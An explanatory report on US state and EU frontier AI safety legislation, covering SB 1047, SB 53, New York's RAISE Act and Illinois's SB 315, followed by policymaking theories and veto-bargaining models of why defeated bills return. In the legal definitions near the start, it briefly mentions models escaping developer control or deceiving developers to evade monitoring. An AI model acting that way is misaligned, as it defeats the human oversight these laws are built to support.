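# Why frontier AI bills fail, come back and sometimes pass

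## What is a frontier AI bill, and in what ways can it fail?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law on the safety of the most capable AI models of its day, known as frontier models. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. Deepfakes, hiring software and children's chatbots fall under other laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful of frontier bills per session among the thousands of AI-related bills the firm tracks in US states. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union included rules for the same class of models in its AI Act in 2024. The US Congress has passed no frontier law, although Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that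 it had dozens of AI bills before it in September 2026.

Few of these laws passed easily. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed her state's bill only after legislators agreed to change it. Whether these were defeats or victories depends on what the bills contain and on what counts as the same bill coming back.

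### Which models and which companies

California's definitions have become the common ones. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as a model with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

An operation here is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The figure is the total number of operations, not the number per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, but ten thousand of them working together would need about 116 days. The total also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages.

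Legislators care about what a model can do, but they use computing power as a stand-in. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, whereas a developer planning a training run knows roughly how much computing it will use. SB 53 orders California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and the criteria for that review explain the choice fairly well: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Computing power meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because outsiders often have to estimate it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26.

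The 10^26 threshold goes back to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The EU's thresholds are lower, with basic duties beginning at 10^23 operations and the heaviest at 10^25, and the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model directly. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers build more capable models with less computing. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and would then need further legislation.

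Revenue is the second filter. California defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, according to the findings. Only large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois use materially identical thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, instead uses spending thresholds of over $5 million in computing on the model itself and over $100 million on the developer's models in the past twelve months.

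The three state laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

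### What the bills require

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice for these models, a set of commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer should assess and reduce the risks of its models, write down how it does both, and publish that document, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

Most of a frontier AI bill's other requirements depend on a document called the safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in it how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company, not the state, sets the thresholds, but the law obliges it to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements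 about compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check them.

Incident reports are one of those means. A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, injury or death caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

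Whistleblower protection covers employees who tell the authorities about such dangers. The frontier laws in California and Illinois include it, but New York's legislators removed it from theirs.

Third-party audits, in which an organisation independent of the developer checks its safety practices, are more contentious. California and New York require large developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors. Illinois will require an annual compliance audit from 2028, and neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other.

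"Liability" can mean two things. The first is a penalty for breaking the act itself, for example by failing to publish a framework. California, New York and Illinois all have such penalties, which only their attorneys general can enforce. The maximum is $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York and Illinois. The second is a developer's responsibility for harm that its model causes, which was one of the disputed issues in SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, lists liability among the things that SB 53's backers traded away.

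These duties differ in how much they change what companies do. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them mostly makes existing practice mandatory. Audits and liability for harm let outsiders judge a company's conduct, so companies have more reason to fight them.

### How a bill becomes law

A state legislator introduces a bill in one of the two chambers. A committee hears it and can amend it, pass it on or hold it back. If the whole chamber votes in favour, the other chamber goes through the same steps. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Once both chambers have approved the same text, the bill goes to the governor.

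SB 53 shows why concurrence matters. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, added the transparency rules in July 2025, six months after the bill was introduced, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The California Legislature's floor analysis lists the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents among the Assembly's amendments of 5 September. The Senate therefore had to vote on the core of the law at the end of the legislative process. It concurred by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

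A governor can sign or veto a bill, and legislators can override a veto, which in California takes two thirds of each chamber. After California's session closed on 31 August 2026, Newsom had 30 days to act, and any bill he neither signed nor vetoed would have become law without his signature, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on the agreed condition that the legislature then changes it through a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier bill, the RAISE Act, on those terms on 19 December 2025, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

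In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators for the three then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. No one can then veto the law as a governor could, so if a provision fails, it is usually because negotiators removed it.

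### Ways to fail

Most bills that fail do so in committee. The chair never schedules a vote, or the members hold the bill, and often nobody has to give a reason. A veto is much more informative, because both chambers have already passed the bill and the governor normally publishes objections that a sponsor can answer in the next draft.

Bills also lapse when a session ends before the final vote. A California bill that had not passed by 31 August 2026 has to be reintroduced in the new session, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Every bill pending in the US Congress will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including a House bill on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, which Baeza Garcia (2026) covered in July in *Bipartisan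 AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Withdrawal means that the people behind a proposal pull it themselves, usually because they expect to lose or want to trade it for something else. They can also withdraw part of a bill. In 2025 Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill and passed the rest. That November, Republicans again sought to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The idea returned in June 2026 as a three-year version in a bipartisan draft (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The July House bill came out of that draft.

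A bill that passes without its central duties is the hardest kind of failure to score, because it still becomes law. SB 53 gained a duty to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. The RAISE Act lost a similar duty between its first version and the signed text. Which duties were central is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who wanted developers to answer for harm may see SB 53 as a defeat, even though it became law. Singer and colleagues call it "a critical first step" because they see its purpose as producing evidence for later laws.

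A more concrete test is whether the law makes developers do anything they could legally have skipped before. SB 53 passes this test, though it is weaker than its supporters first wanted. A large developer could previously abandon its safety framework whenever it liked, and now it faces a penalty for doing so.

### When does a later bill count as a return?

A later bill is a successor to an earlier one if it addresses the same problem and keeps a recognisable part of the earlier provisions. Addressing the same problem is not enough, because every new AI safety bill would then count as a successor to every old one. The provisions need not be identical, because sponsors revise defeated bills to get them passed, and requiring an exact match would rule out nearly every later bill. A shared sponsor is good supporting evidence but not a requirement, since legislators leave office and others take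 up their causes.

SB 53 clearly meets the test. Like SB 1047, it addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models, and it keeps that bill's safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The two bills also have the same author. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* treats them as linked, with little argument.

Illinois is a less clear case of a bill coming back. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the state's law, SB 315, follows the California and New York models. It also contains the mandatory audit that had been dropped from both. The audit did come back, but in a legislature that had not rejected it before. A second Illinois bill, SB 3312, would also have required incident reports and published safety protocols. It was still pending in March 2026, according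 to the Free State Foundation (2026), so it was a parallel proposal in the same session and is unlikely to be a failed earlier version of SB 315.

Ideas from a failed bill can also return without a new bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, using a "kill switch", and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In September 2026, Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) to ask for advice on requiring one. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The recommendations that followed on 18 November include state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,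 2026). They are proposals that nobody has yet had to vote on.

The number of successful returns therefore depends on the definition. If a return requires a formal defeat followed by a successor from the same legislature, there is one, in California. Counting New York's act, which was signed and then amended, makes two, and counting provisions that reappear in another state adds Illinois. California's SB 813 of September 2026 is a fourth if it counts as a partial return of the audit that was dropped from SB 53, although *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the bill's framework for independent assessments as voluntary. The strict definition is the right one for calculating how often defeated bills become law, because the looser ones include successes that didn't follow a defeat. The looser ones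 are still useful for tracing an idea from one bill to another.

### The main cases

| Jurisdiction | First attempt | How it ended | Later attempt | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | SB 53 (2025) | Law |
| California | Shutdown duty in SB 1047 | Fell with the veto | Executive order and recommendations (2026) | Proposal only |
| California | Outside evaluator duty in SB 53 | Removed before final vote | SB 813 (2026) | Law, but voluntary |
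| New York | RAISE Act (June 2025) | Signed on condition of changes | Chapter amendment (2026) | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | Signed | None needed | Law, audits from 2028 |
| Michigan | HB 4668 (2025) | Pending in June 2026 | None | No law as of October 2026 |
| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | None | No law as of October 2026 |
| European Union | General-purpose model rules in the AI Act | Contested in negotiation | Compromise text (2024) | Law |
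| US Congress | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Dropped from budget bill | New attempts (2025 and 2026) | Not law |
| US Congress | Frontier rules in a bipartisan draft (June 2026) | Split off from the draft | Separate House bill (July 2026) | Not law |

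## How do theories of policymaking explain defeat followed by passage?

When a legislature passes a bill that failed a year or two earlier, most of the people involved are usually the same, so something else must have changed: the text, the circumstances, or what the two sides know about each other. Political scientists have four main relevant theories, which disagree mostly about which change matters. Nobody designed these theories with AI in mind, and much of the evidence for them comes from the US federal government.

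Part of the answer is that governments are short of time. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the fact that policymakers face far more problems than they can attend to, which explains why most ideas never reach the agenda. He then asks why some proposals that do reach it still fail. Vetoed bills are an example.

### Multiple streams

John Kingdon introduced the multiple streams framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought that policymaking often runs backwards. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) explains that policy entrepreneurs, the people who invest time and reputation in a proposal, tend to work out a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to. They can do this because politicians are busy, often don't know in advance what policy they want, and work under ambiguity, meaning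 there are several reasonable ways to see the same facts. More data does not remove ambiguity. For example, a powerful AI model can look like a safety problem, a commercial opportunity or a military asset, and measuring its abilities better will not settle which way to see it.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should address. A worsening statistic, bad results from an existing programme or a focusing event such as a serious accident can prompt this. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and combine solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, parties, interest groups and the national mood, which is what politicians believe the public wants. A proposal reaches the agenda when someone joins a problem, a solution and a favourable political moment, a step Kingdon called coupling.

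Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that, in Kingdon's account of the United States, attention can move from one problem to another in days, but solutions take years to develop. Specialists have to get used to an idea, find its faults and change it until enough of them accept it, a process Kingdon called "softening up". The ideas that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and likely to win a majority.

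On this view, a defeat can be part of the softening up. The sponsor of the next bill can use the objections raised by the governor, in committee hearings and in opponents' analyses. A sponsor who starts drafting only after an accident will probably be too late.

According to Herweg and colleagues, a policy window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream but not in the policy stream. So a sponsor who has fixed every fault in a defeated bill may still have to wait for an event, an election or a change of mood. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by a new session or a change of government, but those opened by accidents are not.

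Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which summarises Kingdon, lists several reasons why policy windows close: a crisis passes, a key person leaves, no single alternative emerges, or the problem seems to have been fixed. The last reason matters for anyone thinking of accepting a weaker bill, because a modest law can make legislators feel they have dealt with the issue. The provisions the sponsor gave up then have to wait for another window. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone manages to use them.

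### Why a bill can reach a vote and still fail

Kingdon mainly explained how proposals reach the agenda. That leaves out the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill, the later stage at which many frontier AI bills have failed.

Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer filled this gap in 2015 by adding a second coupling. In their version, success at the agenda stage opens a decision window. A political entrepreneur, meaning someone in an elected leadership position who backs the proposal, then has to put together the votes to adopt it. They list three tools for doing so. Concessions weaken or narrow the bill. Package deals give reluctant legislators something they want in another bill or another part of the same one. Manipulation, in this literature, includes presenting the proposal differently, for example as a transparency measure instead of a restriction.

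Herweg applied the same distinction to the European Union in a 2017 book, using the terms agenda coupling and decision coupling. The distinction fits the EU well because one institution proposes laws there and others adopt them.

The two couplings can conflict, because what gets a proposal onto the agenda can also make it harder to adopt. Bandau (2021) argues in *Squaring the Circle* that ideological conviction or the hope of winning votes can carry a proposal onto the decision agenda despite technical and legal doubts, leaving the politicians who promoted it with something they cannot easily adopt. A sponsor may gain attention for an AI bill by making it sweeping, and then find that the governor objects to the sweeping parts.

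The framework therefore implies that a bill that failed because few legislators saw a problem should come back only after a new window opens. If the problem was already on the agenda and the deal fell apart, the bill can return quickly with much the same purpose and different terms. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 in a single year looks more like the second case, although a change in the political climate could also have helped.

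### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones presented punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) to explain why most policies barely change for years while a few undergo large, sudden changes. The textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* traces both patterns to limits on attention. Decision-makers cannot consider every issue at once, so they concentrate on a few and ignore most.

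When an issue gets little public attention, a small group of specialists, officials and affected companies usually sets the policy. They share a favourable view of it, and outsiders have little reason to question it. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes how public debate can either reinforce such a policy or call its basis into question. Reinforcement allows only modest change, but questioning the policy's basis makes large reversals possible, partly because attention attracts more attention. New groups join the dispute, more politicians see something to gain from it, and journalists follow them.

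Baumgartner and Jones emphasized venues, the bodies with the power to decide an issue. A group that loses in one venue can try another, such as a court, an agency, a different committee or a different level of government. Their best-known example is civilian nuclear power in the United States. After the Second World War, a federal agency and a friendly congressional committee promoted it as cheap and modern. Opponents later drew attention to its dangers and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees, where the industry had fewer allies. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s.

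The theory predicts that bills will normally be defeated, because the institutions favour existing rules. Several defeats in a row are weak evidence of what will happen once people see the issue differently. The theory also predicts that a breakthrough, when it comes, will be large. A law that goes further than the defeated bill therefore fits the theory better than one that passes after its sponsor has removed the most demanding duties.

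The idea of venues is easier to apply to frontier AI. Supporters of mandatory audits failed to get them in California and New York but succeeded in Illinois. Opponents of state AI laws also changed venue when they asked Congress to block those laws.

### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier introduced the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. He thought the important actors in a policy dispute are coalitions rather than single organisations. Each coalition is made up of legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs and coordinate what they do. Coalitions often last longer than any one bill, so Sabatier recommended studying policy over a decade or more.

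Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, connect this framework to Kingdon's by asking who makes up each stream. They place advocacy coalitions in the politics stream, where groups compete to have their preferred option adopted.

Sabatier sorted beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets or the state. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole policy area. For frontier AI, one example is the belief that a developer should have legal duties before its model has harmed anyone. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a computing threshold or the deadline for reporting an incident. People give up secondary beliefs fairly readily when experience or evidence goes against them, but they tend to explain away evidence against their core beliefs.

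This theory predicts that, between defeat and passage, the coalition will keep its central aim and change the details of its bill. Sabatier called this policy-oriented learning, and expected more of it when the two sides argue in a forum where professional standards apply, such as an expert panel, than when they argue in public. Learning alone should produce fairly small changes. Larger ones usually need a shock, such as an election, an economic crisis or a disaster, that gives one coalition new resources or weakens the other.

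Coalitions can also settle. A policy broker is someone who mainly wants to limit the conflict and find terms both sides can accept. Brokers do best in what later versions of the framework call a hurting stalemate, where each side finds the status quo unacceptable and has no better venue in which to pursue its goals. The second condition is hard to meet. A company has less reason to compromise on a state bill if it expects Congress to displace state law, and campaigners have less reason to give up audits in that bill if they expect to win in the next state.

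Sabatier hypothesized that the core of a government's policy will survive as long as the coalition that established it stays in power there, unless a higher level of government imposes a change. A coalition that cannot win over a state's legislature therefore has good reason to seek a federal law that preempts the state's.

### Veto bargaining

Veto bargaining models describe what a governor does with a bill much more exactly than the previous three theories. They go back to Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who in 1978 analysed a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep the status quo.

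Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, apply this to legislatures and executives. They place all possible policies on a line. The legislature and the executive each have an ideal point on it and prefer policies closer to that point. Suppose the executive's ideal is *p* and the status quo is a milder policy, *q*. The executive will sign any bill between *q* and 2*p* − *q*, because all of them are at least as close to *p* as the status quo is. Legislators whose own ideal is at least as strict as 2*p* − *q* should offer exactly that.

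In this simple model, vetoes never happen. Legislators know what the executive will accept, so they pass either an acceptable bill or none. The power to veto still matters a great deal, because it leads legislators to move bills towards the executive's ideal before anyone votes on them. Few vetoes can therefore be a sign of a strong executive. Letting the legislature try again doesn't change the result. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by David Primo that a proposer with full information makes the same offer however many rounds there are.

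The simple model does not explain why a legislature would pass a bill, see it vetoed and then get a revised bill signed. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron argued that legislators do not know exactly what the executive will accept. They begin with a fairly tough bill, learn from the veto and return with a milder one. He called this sequential veto bargaining.

An executive who finds the first bill acceptable may veto it anyway, hoping that legislators will conclude that they face a tougher opponent and offer more. Cameron points out in *The Presidential Veto* that this is risky, since the bill may never come back. A veto usually ends less important bills, and he suggests that this is because floor time in Congress is scarce. Important bills have powerful backers who can get them back on the agenda.

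Because of that difference in staying power, Cameron and McCarty also expect that when a legislature and an executive disagree, important bills will be vetoed more often than minor ones, return more often, and return with smaller concessions. They expect fewer vetoes of important bills near the end of a session, when an executive can no longer hope for a better offer.

### A worked example

Suppose that the strictness of an AI law runs from 0, which means no law, to 8, which is the legislature's ideal. The legislature's payoff equals the strictness of the law it gets. The governor may be one of two types:

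- A tough governor has an ideal of 2. No law is two steps away from that, so this governor signs anything up to 4, which is also two steps away.
- An accommodating governor has an ideal of 4. No law is four steps away, so this governor would sign anything up to 8 if there were only one round.

The legislature thinks there is a 60% chance that the governor is accommodating. If the governor vetoes the first bill, there is an 80% chance that the legislature can pass a second one, and it cannot try again after that. A governor who is indifferent between signing and vetoing will sign.

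The safe choice is to offer 4 at once. Both types sign, and the legislature gets 4 for certain.

Now suppose that the legislature offers 8 and the governor judges each bill only against the status quo, without looking ahead. An accommodating governor signs, which gives the legislature 8 with a probability of 0.6. A tough governor vetoes. The legislature then knows whom it is dealing with, and if the bill returns, it offers 4 and gets a signature. Its expected payoff is:

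0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 + 1.28 = 6.08

This is much better than 4, and it is why starting high looks attractive.

But an accommodating governor who looks ahead will not sign 8. By vetoing, this governor can be mistaken for a tough one and has an 80% chance of being offered 4, the accommodating governor's ideal. The other 20% of the time, the state is left with no law, which is four steps from that ideal. The expected distance after a veto is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, compared with 4 after signing, so the veto is better for this governor.

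To get a signature in the first round, the legislature has to offer an accommodating governor something no more than 0.8 steps from 4. The strictest such bill is 4.8. A tough governor will still veto it, because it is above 4, so the offer separates the two types. Economists call this screening. The expected payoff is:

0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.88 + 1.28 = 4.16

The legislature gains only 0.16 over the safe offer and runs an 8% risk (0.4 × 0.2) of ending up with no law. Starting high has lost nearly all its advantage because the governor anticipates the legislature's next move.

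Changing the chance of a return shows where the advantage went:

| Chance that a vetoed bill returns | Best screening offer | Expected payoff from that offer if the governor looks ahead | Expected payoff from offering 8 if the governor does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.16 | 6.08 |

A chance to try again after a veto helps the legislature if the governor judges each bill without considering later ones. But a governor who expects the sponsor to return next year with a milder bill has less reason to sign this year's, so the second chance hurts the legislature. Cameron and McCarty find the same effect in an example with different numbers, where a moderate executive signs the legislature's ideal bill as a first offer only if a veto has at least a 60% chance of ending the bargaining.

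If the governor looks ahead, the first bill is already moderate, at 4.8, and the second is only slightly milder, at 4. A larger cut, from 8 to 4, suggests that legislators did not expect the governor to hold out, or that they wanted something other than a signature.

These results depend on what each side expects the other to do next. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, by Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, shows that a proposer can start with a mild bill that only the tough type would sign, then offer a stricter one if the executive refuses, instead of softening. For instance, suppose that the accommodating governor's ideal were 4.5 and that a vetoed bill were certain to return. The legislature could open with a bill just under 1. A tough governor would sign it, since the next bill would be far worse for that governor. An accommodating governor would veto it, because 8 is slightly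 closer to 4.5 than just under 1 is. The legislature would then know that 8 is acceptable and offer it. On average, it would get about 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2, compared with 4 from the safe offer.

A real sponsor is unlikely to plan this, because it means asking colleagues to vote for a nearly empty bill in the hope of a veto. But the possibility casts doubt on the common assumption that a vetoed bill has to come back weaker. Ali and colleagues find that the ordinary pattern, in which the proposer concedes step by step, can also be an equilibrium, so which pattern occurs may depend on local bargaining habits.

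### When the legislature wants the veto

In the theories above, legislators want their bill to become law. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty proposed in 2001 that legislators sometimes want a veto instead. In their blame-game model, the legislature knows what the executive will reject, but voters do not. Legislators pass a popular bill that the executive is bound to veto, and the veto shows voters that the executive holds views they dislike.

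In Cameron and McCarty's model, this strategy works only if voters are unsure about the executive's views, since otherwise they would learn nothing new from a veto. The executive must also care more about the policy, relative to public image, than the legislature does. Blame-game vetoes should be more common in election years and should lower the executive's public support. Cameron and McCarty consider the model most plausible when rival parties or factions control the two branches.

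The usual example is family leave. The Democratic Congress passed a bill shortly before the 1992 election, although President George H. W. Bush had publicly opposed it and the Democrats lacked the votes to override a veto. Bush vetoed it. The Democrats campaigned on the issue, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, call this a quintessential case of blame-game politics. The change of president made passage possible, without the sponsors needing to learn anything about Bush.

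Cameron and Gibson think that the wish to blame opponents cannot by itself explain why House Republicans voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. None of the bills could become law, and one failed attempt would have been enough to show voters who was blocking repeal. Cameron and Gibson suggest that the legislators were also proving their commitment to their own activists and donors, which they call virtue signaling. If they are right, such bills should keep returning without concessions until the balance of power changes.

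Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* tests how common the blame game is, in which legislators pass a bill because they want the president to veto it. A veto should be expected when the bill passes if legislators want one, but uncertain if they are still learning what the president will accept. Gilmour read newspaper reports from the time of final passage for bills that presidents vetoed in six Congresses between 1987 and 2000. Leaving out minor bills, he counted 30 vetoes that reporters had treated as practically certain, 17 that the president had threatened and 13 that were uncertain. The remaining 18 were surprises, overrides or bills with veto-proof majorities.

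Threats can be bluffs, so Gilmour also checked 86 important bills that became law in the same Congresses. Reporters had not considered a veto certain for any of them, and only one passed while a veto threat was still in place. This is good evidence that the forecasts were reliable.

He then looked at cases in which one president vetoed two bills on much the same subject, where bargaining ought to be easiest to find. Of twelve such chains from Eisenhower to Clinton, seven consisted entirely of predictable vetoes. The exceptions included a 1959 housing bill, which Congress scaled back after each of two vetoes until Eisenhower accepted the third version. His administration had not clearly threatened either veto.

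The test is better at ruling out uncertainty than at showing that a veto was part of a blame game. Gilmour classed only 28 of the 47 certain or threatened vetoes as likely blame-game cases, relying on his own judgement of which issues would embarrass a president. Reporters on the day of final passage also knew more than the sponsors did when they drafted the bill months earlier. By the final vote, some legislators may have been too committed to the bill to drop it. Cameron, using a stricter definition, found very few blame-game vetoes in the decades before 1992.

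All six Congresses in Gilmour's study faced a president of the other party. His result is therefore weak evidence about a state where one party controls both branches. Democrats held California's legislature and governorship when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Democratic legislators had little to gain from making him look extreme. Uncertainty about what he would sign, or a real disagreement over the bill, is a more natural explanation for the veto.

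### Two objections

Critics of the multiple streams framework complain that it is too easy to apply. After a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find an event that drew attention to the problem, a draft that was ready and a politician who brought the two together. If the law did not pass, the researcher can conclude that no policy window opened or that nobody used it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, identified 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they accept that much of the literature has used its terms loosely. They quote an earlier review which found that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean.

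They reply that the field has been improving, because researchers now test a common set of hypotheses systematically in different countries and policy areas. This answers the complaint about loose definitions, but it answers the one about hindsight only if researchers decide what counts as a window before they know what happened, and also study the bills that did not pass. For AI bills, that would mean listing the elections, incidents and new legislative sessions in a given period and checking whether bills passed more often just after them than at other times.

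Veto bargaining has the opposite weakness. Its predictions are precise, but they depend on reducing a bill to one number, and a governor may like some provisions and oppose others. Suppose that a legislature values a duty to publish safety frameworks at 3 and liability for harm at 1, while the governor values them at 1 and −3. A bill with both provisions is worth −2 to the governor, who vetoes it. Without liability, the bill is worth 1, so the governor signs it and the legislature keeps three quarters of the value it wanted. A legislature that considered only the bill's overall strictness might have weakened both provisions and lost more than necessary.

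Cameron and McCarty reply that most predictions of the simpler models would hold with several dimensions, provided that each side acts as if it were one person. They make an exception for models in which one player's actions reveal information to another. Sequential veto bargaining is one of these, and they describe its behaviour with several dimensions as an open question. Their reply therefore supports the claim that a veto power pulls legislation towards the executive's position, but gives much less support to the claim that a vetoed bill will return in a generally milder form.

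### What would tell the theories apart

All of these theories allow for a bill to fail and then pass, so that outcome alone is a weak test of them. They differ on what should happen between the defeat and the passage.

| Theory | Expected change before passage | Expected second bill | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | An event, an election or a shift in mood, or a new deal on an issue already on the agenda | A solution that specialists had already worked on | Passage no more likely after windows than at other times |
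| Punctuated equilibrium | A new public understanding of the issue, or a new venue | A large change from existing policy | A steady series of small steps |
| Advocacy coalitions | Learning, a shock, or a stalemate that brings in a broker | Same central aim, different details | Coalitions abandoning core beliefs without a shock |
| Sequential veto bargaining | Better knowledge of what the executive will accept | Milder, and usually with more votes | A veto that everyone expected, or a return without concessions |
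| Blame game | A new executive or a new balance of power | Little changed until then | Sponsors surprised by the veto and quick to compromise |

The most useful evidence would be a record of what sponsors expected when they sent the first bill to the governor. Private notes and emails would be best, but news reports from the same week are a reasonable substitute, as Gilmour's study shows. Interviews conducted after a bill has passed are weaker evidence, because everyone involved then has a reason to describe the earlier defeat as part of a plan.

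Comparing the two versions of a bill also helps test bargaining theory, as long as we account for who was in office. Cameron and Gibson expect a re-passed bill to contain concessions and win more votes if the same people still hold power. If an election has replaced some of them, a bill can pass without concessions, and this doesn't contradict the theory.

It is harder to tell whether the legislature learned the governor's limit or the governor changed position. In the worked example, a tough governor signs anything up to 4. If an accident moved that governor's ideal from 2 to 3, the limit would rise to 6. A second bill of 4 would fit the first explanation, while a second bill of 6 would suggest that the accident had changed the governor's position. Researchers cannot measure the strictness of a real bill this precisely, but they can check the order of events. An incident cannot have caused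 concessions that a sponsor made before it. A governor who rejected a provision before an incident and signs it afterward has probably changed position, especially if nothing else in the bill compensates for it.

More than one theory can be right about the same law. A coalition may keep promoting an idea for years, an incident may bring it back to the agenda, and bargaining with the governor may determine how strict the law is. The theories then explain different stages, and they conflict only where they attribute the same stage to different causes.

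## How often do defeated bills return and become law?

Most defeated bills never become law, even when someone reintroduces them. A prominent bill that is vetoed has better prospects, and one in three is a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of passing in some form during the next two-year session. The estimate is partly a judgement, because each available count covers only part of the path from defeat to law. The counts come mostly from Congress and California and include bills of every kind, from textile quotas to school start times.

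### Bills that return to Congress

González-Aller (2018), in *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, examined 105,636 bills introduced in the House of Representatives between 1979 and 2015. She counted a bill as recycled if the same member had already introduced one with the same title. About 5% of bills become law in each two-year Congress. She used logistic regression to estimate how much being recycled raises or lowers a bill's odds of success when the other measured features, including the sponsor's party, seniority and committee seats, stay the same.

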